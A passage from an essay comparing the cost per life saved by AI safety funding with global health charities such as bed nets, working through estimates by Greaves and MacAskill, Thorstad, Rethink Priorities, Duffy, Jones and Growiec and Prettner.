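The average is 74%, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. Someone who wanted to match the $13.6 million career with health donations would have to give $18.4 million in the middle of the career, or $5.1 million a year. The student acknowledged making up the 10%, but the reasoning still matters because it makes the estimate for nets depend on beliefs about AI. A donor who expects AGI within a few years would need to adjust GiveWell's figure before comparing it with an AI figure.

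In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had never forecast a 0.75% risk. Its 2022 estimate was 25%, and no member had gone as low as 0.75%. The AGI forecast that the student dated to January 2026 was actually from January 2023, and the forecaster considered it out of date. The student could not say where the 0.75% had come from and thought it had probably gone unchecked while Claude was finding sources. The student left the text unchanged apart from a correction at the top, and now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

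With the other inputs unchanged, a risk of 25% multiplies the career's value by 33. The reported $13.6 million becomes about $450 million, and the $6.6 million rebuilt from the stated inputs becomes about $220 million. The error lowered the estimate, so correcting it strengthens the student's case for safety research. But an input could be wrong by a factor of 33 without making the answer look odd, which is a bad sign for estimates of this kind. The forecaster noticed the error because the student had listed the inputs with their sources.

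Even without the correction, the student's conclusion does not depend entirely on counting future people. Counting only the eight billion people alive now would reduce the reported $13.6 million to about $1.2 million. Matching that would take health donations of about $450,000 a year throughout the career, which is more than most graduates could give.

### Estimates that count the far future

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. For AI they chose inputs below expert opinion on purpose. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The absolute risk falls by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 lowers it by one part in a trillion. They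 then multiply by three estimates of how many people, or beings of similar moral status, are still to come:

| Expected future beings | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. The larger estimates allow some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds exist. By comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $100 on bed nets saves 0.025 lives.

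If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same assumptions give 80,000 lives saved per billion dollars, or $12,500 per life. That is about three times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill use for nets, so their argument depends on counting future people. The comparison doesn't show that AI safety is worse than nets for people alive today, because they meant their inputs as a lower bound.

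Greaves and MacAskill's unit also differs from GiveWell's. The catastrophes they have in mind include an AI takeover, or an authoritarian regime that uses AI to stay in power forever. Either could leave a very large population living badly, and preventing it might avert no deaths. They therefore say that the spending is "as valuable as" saving so many lives, which means they judge the two equally good rather than count deaths averted.

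Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate, because astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they strike. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives and $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02, both fewer than the same money saves when spent on bed nets. Of the opportunities for which Greaves and MacAskill estimate the effect of further spending, only AI safety beats nets on the restricted estimate, and its inputs have the least evidence behind them. Anyone who rejects the larger estimates of the future's size as too speculative therefore has to rely on the AI figure to argue that any of these opportunities beats nets.

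*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) presents the same reduction in risk more carefully, as a conditional. If £1 billion lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, then donating £10,000 would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four lives if the money went to the best health charities. The paper gets its figure of 100 trillion expected future people by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people per century. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether £1 billion would reduce the risk by that much.

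### Other routes to a price

The Pennsylvania student knew of one earlier attempt to value a career in AI safety, a table that another prospective researcher published in 2022. The table estimates the expected benefit under a range of opinions, from very sceptical to very worried. It originally assumed that the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided the benefit equally among the researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, whereas someone choosing a career needs to know the marginal contribution, or how much one more researcher would add. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the second 500 add less than the first. The table's creator then added a correction for this.

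According to the 2022 table, safety work looks unimportant only to someone with an unusual set of confident beliefs: that the field will be well staffed, that it will very probably fail, and that humanity is likely to die out soon anyway. This is a useful test of how robust the case is, but it is limited by how sceptical a view its author could imagine. The table also assumed that safety research does more good than harm.

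*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, measures the benefit in years of life instead. Its low estimate assumes extinction in 30 years and includes only people alive today, who would otherwise have had 40 years left. Each would lose 10 years, for a total of 83 billion. If the whole field has a 1% chance of reducing extinction risk by 1%, it saves an expected 8.3 million years. Divided among 10,000 researchers working for 20 years, that is about 40 years of life, or one life, per year of work. The central estimate assumes extinction in ten years, longer lives, a growing population, and a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers reduce the risk by 5% within five years. The result is one life saved for every five minutes of work.

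The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000, and even the lower one may be too high. Neither calculation multiplies by the probability of extinction, so both are correct only if the reductions are in percentage points. The central case would then mean a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points. If the reductions are instead fractions of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, both results are ten times too high.

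The same ambiguity affects a calculation in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. It starts from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Assuming 30 years of spending and a total risk of 10%, the cost per present life is:

($100 million × 30) ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375

This treats the 1% as a share of the risk, which seems the more reasonable reading. If 80,000 Hours meant one percentage point, the price drops to $37.50.

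A different method estimates the value of delaying AGI. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and there are roughly ten billion people, then postponing it by one day gains a billion expected days of life. One forum writer valued each of these days at $0.50, a rough figure derived from GiveWell's costs, and concluded that a day's delay was worth $500 million. This avoids having to estimate how much research reduces the risk, but a donor would still need to know how many days of delay a donation could be expected to gain per dollar, for example by funding a campaign for regulation.

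*Introducing Impact List*, posted in July 2026, describes a website that ranks 73 philanthropists by the expected lives their donations save. Each of its 28 cause areas has its own cost per life saved, which puts AI safety and global health on the same scale. AI models made most of the estimates, largely by synthesising research by effective altruists, and the site's creator reviewed some by hand. Users can change the assumptions and re-rank the donors.

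The site counts 80 quality-adjusted life years as one life. A quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. One commenter thought 80 was unrealistic, since by his reckoning GiveWell counts preventing a child's death as about 37 healthy years and an adult's as about 30. Another pointed out that most readers would expect such a list to count people whose lives a donor had already saved, not people who might otherwise die in a future catastrophe. The creator agreed that "life equivalents" might be a better label.

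### Basis points, microdooms and research years

Many people who compare projects within AI safety measure how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk a billion dollars removes, without converting the result into lives. The $1,250 example at the start of this section is exactly one basis point per billion dollars. This unit leaves out the number of people at stake, so someone who expects 10²⁰ future people and someone who expects 10⁴⁰ can still agree on which of two projects is better.

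*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* uses a median reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about 2.2 basis points per billion dollars, from a collection of such figures. The number of lives this saves depends heavily on the population counted. Multiplying the reduction by 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar, a result the essay goes on to dispute, while counting only the eight billion people alive today gives about one life saved for every $580. *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* uses 3.95 basis points per billion dollars to score gifts to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It values all other donations at zero, including those to global health, because its author doubts that they are robustly good or bad.

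Converting each figure to a cost per present life puts them on one scale with nets:

| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% risk, 0.1% reduction | 0.04 | $33,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1 | $12,500 |
| 1% risk, 1% reduction | 1 | $1,250 |
| *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction* | 2.2 | $580 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks* | 3.3 | $375 |
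| *Social impact of the donations* | 3.95 | $320 |
| *Introducing Impact List* | 8.3 | $150 |

The last four figures differ by less than a factor of four, but they support one another less than this suggests. The 2.2 is a median of funding bars, the minimum results a funder would accept, and a funder can set a bar that no project has met. The 3.95 concerns spending on catastrophic risks in general, not on AI alone. Impact List draws on the same community's earlier estimates, which partly explains why it agrees with them.

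Basis points are also easy to misread. One reader of a model of institutional reform calculated a figure of about one basis point per billion dollars. The model's maker replied that the correct figure was 100, because the $100 million was a single payment, not an annual one, and added that nobody should put much trust in the absolute numbers.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $40 million. Simple models from when the field had about 350 people estimated that one more career would avert 10 microdooms if returns are constant up to 10,000 people, or 49 if they diminish. A third model assumed that a tenth of researchers account for nine-tenths of the impact, so the average career averts 286 microdooms but the median career averts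 only 31.

On the inputs stated for the April 2026 calculator, a career averts about 0.02 microdooms, or 0.6 with the corrected risk of 25%. The remaining gap with the earlier models comes partly from the larger field and the short career of a beginner, and partly from the student's allowance for work that others would have done anyway. The earlier models also simply assumed that the field could cut the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. This disagreement doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future, so microdooms make it easy to see. But microdooms don't remove every disagreement about the future. Two people may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next ten years but disagree about how much it lowers the total risk, because one of them thinks the danger will last for a thousand years.

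Other evaluators stop even earlier and count research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has scored its training programmes in quality-adjusted research years, which weight researchers' time by factors such as productivity and relevance to safety. An evaluator can partly check this count by tracking what participants go on to do. On the student's assumptions, one average researcher-year removes about five millionths of AI risk, but that rate depends entirely on the unmeasured 5% per doubling. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* mentions an even more modest exercise, an analysis of the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety. Donations to these channels first produce an audience, so estimating lives saved also requires estimating what the viewers will do.

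## Why does the answer swing by orders of magnitude?

Estimates for AI safety range from about $150 to $33,000 per life when they count only people alive today, and including future generations widens the range much further. Each of those estimates multiplies single best guesses. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, instead used a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a software tool in which users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain input. The results show which inputs make the answer so unstable.

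### A model that draws its inputs at random

The model covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It expresses every result as DALYs averted, or an equivalent amount of welfare, per $1,000 of additional spending, so a higher score is better. In a companion study, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy scored the Against Malaria Foundation at about 19, or one DALY averted for every $53. If a young child's death counts as 75 DALYs, preventing that death costs about $3,900, close to GiveWell's figures.

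Rethink Priorities' model picks a random value for each input from the user's range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. Each run also simulates chance events, so a project with a 30% chance of failing fails outright in about 30% of runs. Cutting the project's value by 30% would give the same average, but simulating the failures also shows the user how often the money achieves nothing.

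For global health, the researchers took estimates from GiveWell and others and put a range around them. For existential risk, they had to build their own. They assumed that a project changes the risk only for a few decades. In most draws the project makes no difference, because humanity survives those decades anyway or dies out despite the project. In a few draws it prevents extinction, and they credit it with the years of human life that follow. By default, they stop counting after a thousand years and cap the population at what Earth can support. In a few other draws the project backfires and causes extinction.

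One early user ran the default settings for a very large AI safety project, costing $8 billion to $28 billion. The average was 154 DALYs per $1,000, about seven times the score of a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard. But more than 99.6% of the draws showed no effect, so fewer than 600 draws produced the entire average.

When users extend the horizon beyond a thousand years, existential risk projects have the highest expected value under inputs that Rethink Priorities considers plausible. But the average over 150,000 draws can be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of draws.

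To see how this can happen, suppose a project prevents extinction in six draws per million and causes it in four, and the gain and the loss are equally large. The project is good on average, but a run of 150,000 draws will contain a mean of only 0.9 successes and 0.6 failures. About 41% of such runs will come out positive and 23% negative. In the other 36%, successes and failures will cancel out or neither will occur. A billion draws would contain about 6,000 successes and 4,000 failures, which makes the sign clear. The real model needs even more draws, because the size of the gain or loss also varies enormously.

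More computing power makes the simulated average more precise, but it doesn't help a donor predict what a particular project will do, because the project happens only once and changes nothing in nearly every simulation run.

The size of the gain depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it settles other star systems. Rethink Priorities assumes that settlement spreads outwards at the same speed in every direction. The number of inhabited systems therefore grows roughly with the cube of speed multiplied by time. Adding up all the years that people live along the way gives a total that grows with the cube of the speed and the fourth power of the time:

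total life-years ∝ speed³ × time⁴

The total is 1,000 times larger if settlement is ten times faster, and 10,000 times larger if humanity lasts ten times longer. Nobody knows the speed of settlement or how long humanity will last to within a factor of ten. The value of each life, which GiveWell has spent years trying to estimate, makes little difference by comparison. A commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* said this seems obvious in hindsight and wished the team had written down its predictions first.

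Rethink Priorities calls the model "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons". One reason is that a range for an unknown quantity is also a guess, and much of the average comes from the extreme values, which are the hardest to justify. Another is that the model draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where people settle space quickly, the expected value of reducing existential risk could become hugely negative. Researchers have barely explored such correlations.

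The defaults were also controversial. One early reviewer thought most users would leave them unchanged and that the existential risk defaults were too conservative. This complaint and the warning about correlations are both plausible, but acting on them would move the estimate in opposite directions.

### When a project might do harm

Most published estimates for AI safety leave out the possibility of harm, or treat it as a small deduction, but it can raise the cost per life a great deal. Take the $1 billion of safety work that saves lives at $1,250 each. If it helps only with probability 60% and does equal harm with probability 40%, the expected benefit is:

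0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

The benefit falls to a fifth, so the cost per life rises fivefold, from $1,250 to $6,250. The work was three times as cost-effective as a net campaign at $4,100 per life, but is now a third less cost-effective than that campaign.

| Chance that the work helps | Expected benefit, as a share of the original | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | $1,250 |
| 90% | 0.8 | $1,560 |
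| 70% | 0.4 | $3,130 |
| 60% | 0.2 | $6,250 |
| 55% | 0.1 | $12,500 |
| 51% | 0.02 | $62,500 |

In this example, AI safety is better than nets only if its chance of helping is above about 65%. Small disagreements about that chance matter more as it approaches 50%. Lowering it from 100% to 90% adds about $300 to the cost of saving a life, while lowering it from 60% to 55% adds more than $6,000. The possibility of having no effect matters much less than the possibility of doing harm. A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing nothing would save lives at about $2,100 each.

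The harm may differ in size from the benefit. If it were one and a half times as large, a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of harming would give an expected benefit of zero. Rethink Priorities' launch settings for AI gave a project a 70% chance of helping if it had any effect.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a successor model. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, it scores charitable funds rather than single projects and guides a pooled fund that distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. An example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* suggests how closely benefit and harm can be balanced. For a donor who values only humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight, the fund for AI risk scores 1.1 × 10³⁰ on ordinary expected value and GiveWell scores 20,024.

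The example then repeats the calculation for a donor who distrusts the most optimistic simulations. Results up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight. Above that, the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. GiveWell's score drops by about 1%, to 19,796, but the AI fund's score becomes −2.7 × 10³¹.

These two scores for the AI fund imply that its best few per cent of simulations contribute a gain of roughly 2.8 × 10³¹ and the rest add up to a loss of roughly 2.7 × 10³¹. The positive score is the small difference between the gain and the loss. If the loss were just 5% larger, the fund would also be rated harmful under ordinary expected value. Rethink Priorities says the cut-off at the top 2.5% is a judgement call, and that a different threshold would have given different results.

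### How many people are still to come?

The size of the future is the largest number in most of these calculations, and both benefit and harm scale with it. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better, however far away they are, but objects to how advocates of existential risk reduction do the arithmetic.

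His objection about cumulative risk is to a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that Earth could hold 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years and concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. The calculation is correct only if the cut applies to the total risk of extinction over those billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Bostrom's cut would therefore require enormous reductions in risk, repeated over ten million centuries. People alive now may be able to lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

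The objection about background risk is that preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. Thorstad illustrates it with a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for biosecurity, the effort to prevent engineered pandemics and similar threats. They supposed that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1%, and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life in total. If biological risk is 2% per century, a year of life costs:

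$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶) = $0.125

Thorstad then supposes that the total risk from all sources is 20% per century. Humanity can now expect to last about five more centuries, instead of ten thousand, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life. That figure still assumes that the money lowers biological risk in every future century. If it does so only in this century, the expected gain is:

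(10¹² years of life per century × 0.01 × 0.02) ÷ 0.2 = 1 billion years of life

The cost is now $250 per year of life. Thorstad puts the best global health programmes at about $100, so biosecurity goes from 800 times as cost-effective as global health to about 40% as cost-effective, even though the inputs for the project itself have not changed.

Because the model divides by the total risk, arguing that humanity is in great danger from many directions oddly weakens the case for reducing any one danger. If biological risk is 0.5% per century, the same one-century project costs $1,000 per year of life when total risk is 20%, but only $50 when total risk is 1%.

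Thorstad objects that Earth's capacity is a poor guide to how many people will live on it. Women now have an average of about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and the rate is below two in many countries. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at around 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. High-fertility groups or new technology could reverse the decline, but Thorstad points out that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that decades of labour-saving technology have not stopped the trend.

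Applying his figures to AI shows how much depends on the future. Greaves and MacAskill's reduction of one part in a trillion per $100 applies to this century alone, so the objection about cumulative risk does not affect their estimate. The other two do:

| View of the future | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth, no other risks | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Total risk of 0.1% per century | 10¹³ | 10 |
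| Total risk of 1% per century | 10¹² | 1 |
| Total risk of 20% per century | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| Falling fertility, no catastrophe | 2 to 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02 to 0.03 |

On the two most pessimistic views, AI safety is about as cost-effective as bed nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100 by Greaves and MacAskill's figures. (Adding the eight billion people already alive would raise the figure in the last row to between 0.03 and 0.04.) The result falls by a factor of several thousand even though the money's effect on AI risk stays the same.

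Several replies to Thorstad appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* starts from a much larger possible future, with as many as 10⁵² people. On that scale, removing a few powers of ten hardly matters, provided there is a real chance that humanity will one day be almost safe from extinction. Another critic complained that Thorstad had not found any mathematical mistakes, but had questioned some empirical assumptions that could have been stated more openly.

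The most persuasive reply is that Thorstad treats the long-run risk as a known number. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's million safe years. The expected number of future lives is then about 10¹², because 1% of 10¹⁴ is far larger than the contribution from the other 99%. A hundred dollars then saves about one life, 40 times as many as the same amount spent on nets. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* praised the philosopher Christian Tarsney for considering a range of values for this risk and faulted Thorstad for not doing so.

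Tarsney compared two ways of spending $1 million. The first provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The second slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people start settling the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney found that the second has the higher expected value if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century.

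Thorstad reran this calculation with slower settlers. If each new colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out ships, and stars are five light-years apart, settlement advances at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The long shot is then the better choice only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century. At Tarsney's original threshold, the safe option is 500 times better. Digital minds could change the result again, since their makers could program them to spread.

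The replies show that Thorstad's corrections do not settle the question for anyone who allows for a very long future. But the case for AI safety then depends on the probability that person gives to such a future. It usually also depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts this hypothesis. He also suggests that if people overlooked three important factors in these models, they have probably overlooked others.

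Rethink Priorities' 2026 model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis. In the launch discussion, team members acknowledged that the future might not follow this path and called this a weakness of the model. They also confirmed that placing any weight meaningfully above zero on effects more than 500 years away gives catastrophic risk funds enormous scores. In the AI fund example, that weight would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ before GiveWell's score matched the AI fund's.

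Five of the 14 sets of assumptions behind the pooled fund, with 30% of the total weight between them, ignore everything more than 100 years away. A donor can therefore see results with or without the far future, but a modest discount doesn't reliably produce a modest score. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes the current version, distinguishes two reasons to discount the far future. A project's effects may fade over time, and guesses about whether distant effects are good or bad may be arbitrary, in which case a donor can set those effects aside altogether.

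### What caution does to the ranking

Many people would not simply choose the option with the highest expected value, even if they agreed on every input. In her companion study, Duffy offers a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves 12 people on average and the first saves 9.9, but it is easy to sympathise with someone who picks the first.

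Duffy distinguishes three kinds of caution. Some people want above all to prevent the worst states of the world, such as human extinction. Others dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm. People may also distrust options whose probabilities are very uncertain, which economists call ambiguity aversion. These attitudes can conflict. Someone who most fears extinction has a reason to fund preventive work that someone who fears wasting money has a reason to avoid.

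Duffy models the fear of making no difference by ranking a project's possible results from worst to best and giving extra weight to the worst. She models the fear of bad states of the world with a similar theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, but ranks states of the whole world instead of one project's results. She handles uncertain probabilities by calculating the expected effect under many different assumptions and giving extra weight to the least favourable.

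She applied these methods to two kinds of existential risk project. The "conservative" kind is likely to have some effect and unlikely to backfire. The "risky" kind has a higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each kind, she considered effects lasting roughly 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years.

The table gives some of her results in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, a score of −3 means a loss of more than 1,000, and a score of 0 means between −10 and 10. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

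| Project | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to uncertain probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, long effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Existential risk, conservative, long effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Existential risk, risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Existential risk, conservative, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
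| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four existential risk projects beat malaria nets on expected value. A donor moderately averse to making no difference would rank all four below doing nothing and clearly prefer nets. A donor strongly averse to uncertain probabilities would reject the risky projects but still rank the conservative ones above nets. Campaigns to free hens from cages beat nets in all these cases, though their value depends on how much a hen's welfare counts.

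These reversals don't require extreme caution. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and some chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. According to Duffy, someone who insists on a chance of at least 3% should not fund any of the existential risk projects in her study.

Her projects are not specifically about AI, but the huge AI safety project in Rethink Priorities' launch settings looks much more like the risky kind, because it usually had no effect and might backfire. If that is right, AI safety is the sort of work whose rank depends most on a donor's attitude to risk. Evidence that a project is very unlikely to do harm could therefore matter more to a cautious donor than evidence of a larger possible benefit.

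Caution can also change the ranking within global health. Duffy considered a campaign for road safety laws that had about a 24% chance of success. The campaign was about as cost-effective as nets in expected value, but a low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut its relative value by at least half.

Philosophers disagree about whether donors should be cautious in this way. A donor who is averse to making no difference may choose an option with a worse spread of possible outcomes for the world, which is hard to defend if the aim is only to help others. But Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each be a good reason to divide donations between charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one.

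After these studies, Rethink Priorities decided to keep calculating expected value but to use other decision theories alongside it. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that the 2026 fund does not give everything to AI partly because even a little risk aversion, or doubt about the far future, favours spreading the money. The fund's staff are less confident in how they divide money between AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk than in the rest of their allocation, because that division depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much risk each poses.

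## Why do value-of-life figures and cost-per-life figures disagree?

US regulators commonly value a life at about $10 million, while a donation of about $5,000 to GiveWell's recommended programmes is enough to save one. The $10 million is based on what people would pay to lower their own risk of death, and the $5,000 is what it costs to prevent a death through those programmes. An argument for AI safety can therefore look overwhelming on one scale and weak on the other, even with the same estimate of the risk.

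### What a statistical life is

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, the same kind of figure that IDinsight calculated in Kenya and Ghana by dividing the amount people would pay to reduce their risk of death by the size of the reduction. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

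Agencies infer these payments from what people spend on car safety features, from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, and from surveys. Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that some people mistake the term for the value of a named person's life. The method is meant for small risks. Guidelines from the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2024), explain that the agency's policies slightly lower many people's chance of dying and do not guarantee that any particular person will survive.

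The official figure rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, lists $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The value also varies between countries. IDinsight's figure of about $41,000 for a young child is roughly 1/240 of the American figure of $10 million. Its respondents had far less money, so the gap doesn't show that they cared less about staying alive. A population can use a value of a statistical life to help decide how to spend its own money, but it is a bad way to rank lives across countries.

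If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 330 expected lives among 330 million Americans, which makes it worth $3.3 billion to the United States alone. Health charities that save a life for $5,000 would save 660,000 people with that money, or 2,000 times as many. But $3.3 billion is the most that the United States should pay for the cut in risk, which might cost much less.

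### Jones's model of a selfish American

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

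Jones models a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years. This person places no value on future generations. At the best division:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000 gives a v of about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

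The full model needs more assumptions about what money can achieve. By default, safety work can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones then finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
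|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Work can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

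These results, from the March 2025 version, are inconsistent with the $10 million per life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the equation measures the benefit in years of consumption but includes the cost of only one year of the ten-year programme.

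Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The default case would then justify no spending, and it would take a risk of 5%, rather than 0.5%, to justify spending 8.3% of GDP. Since 5% is the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, anyone who accepts their estimate would still have a case for very large spending. The simpler formula would give about 0.2% of GDP a year instead of 1.8%. That is still more than $50 billion, because the formula assumes that the first dollars do much more good than later ones.

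Under the full model's default assumptions, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would cost $850 per person and lower the risk by about 3.5 in 100,000. That is about $25 million for each expected American life saved, or about $1 million per life if lives worldwide are counted. The donors' estimates for AI safety that count only people alive today are much lower, from about $150 to $33,000 per life. The donors' guesses about effectiveness therefore make a stronger case for at least some American spending than Jones's do.

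### A planner who weighs growth against extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, don't use a value of a statistical life. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner choosing for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main case, consumption grows by 30% a year if AI takes over and serves people well, and by 1.75% a year if it never takes over. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and gains less and less from extra consumption, to the point that even unlimited wealth has a finite value.

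This planner would accept an immediate extinction risk only below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table it draws on gives 0.28%.) If extinction were certain to follow a takeover eventually, the planner would accept it only after a wait of at least 196 years.

The 0.28% figure depends heavily on the level of consumption at which the model assumes being alive is no better than being dead. The published results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of consumption today, or little more than a dollar a year for an average American. People so far above that level have almost nothing left to gain from growth, so the planner takes hardly any risk to get it. If the level is instead set at a dollar a day, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 5%.

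Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to make AI safe. For this, they assume that extra wealth adds value without limit, which they consider conservative. The planner compares a risky future with a safe one in which everyone gives up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. Avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption. Setting a minimum consumption of a dollar a day lowers this only to about 78%.

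They add that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on the estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%. But the 10% assumes a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, and those chances apply only once AI has taken over. The scenario they match to LeCun's view has just a 0.5% chance of a takeover. For an overall risk of 0.01%, their method gives roughly 0.2% of consumption a year, which is still far more than the world spends on AI safety.

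Growiec and Prettner, unlike Jones, do not model how much risk a given amount of money removes. Their 87.5% is the highest price worth paying to remove the risk completely, if money could do that.

### Is extinction the sum of eight billion deaths?

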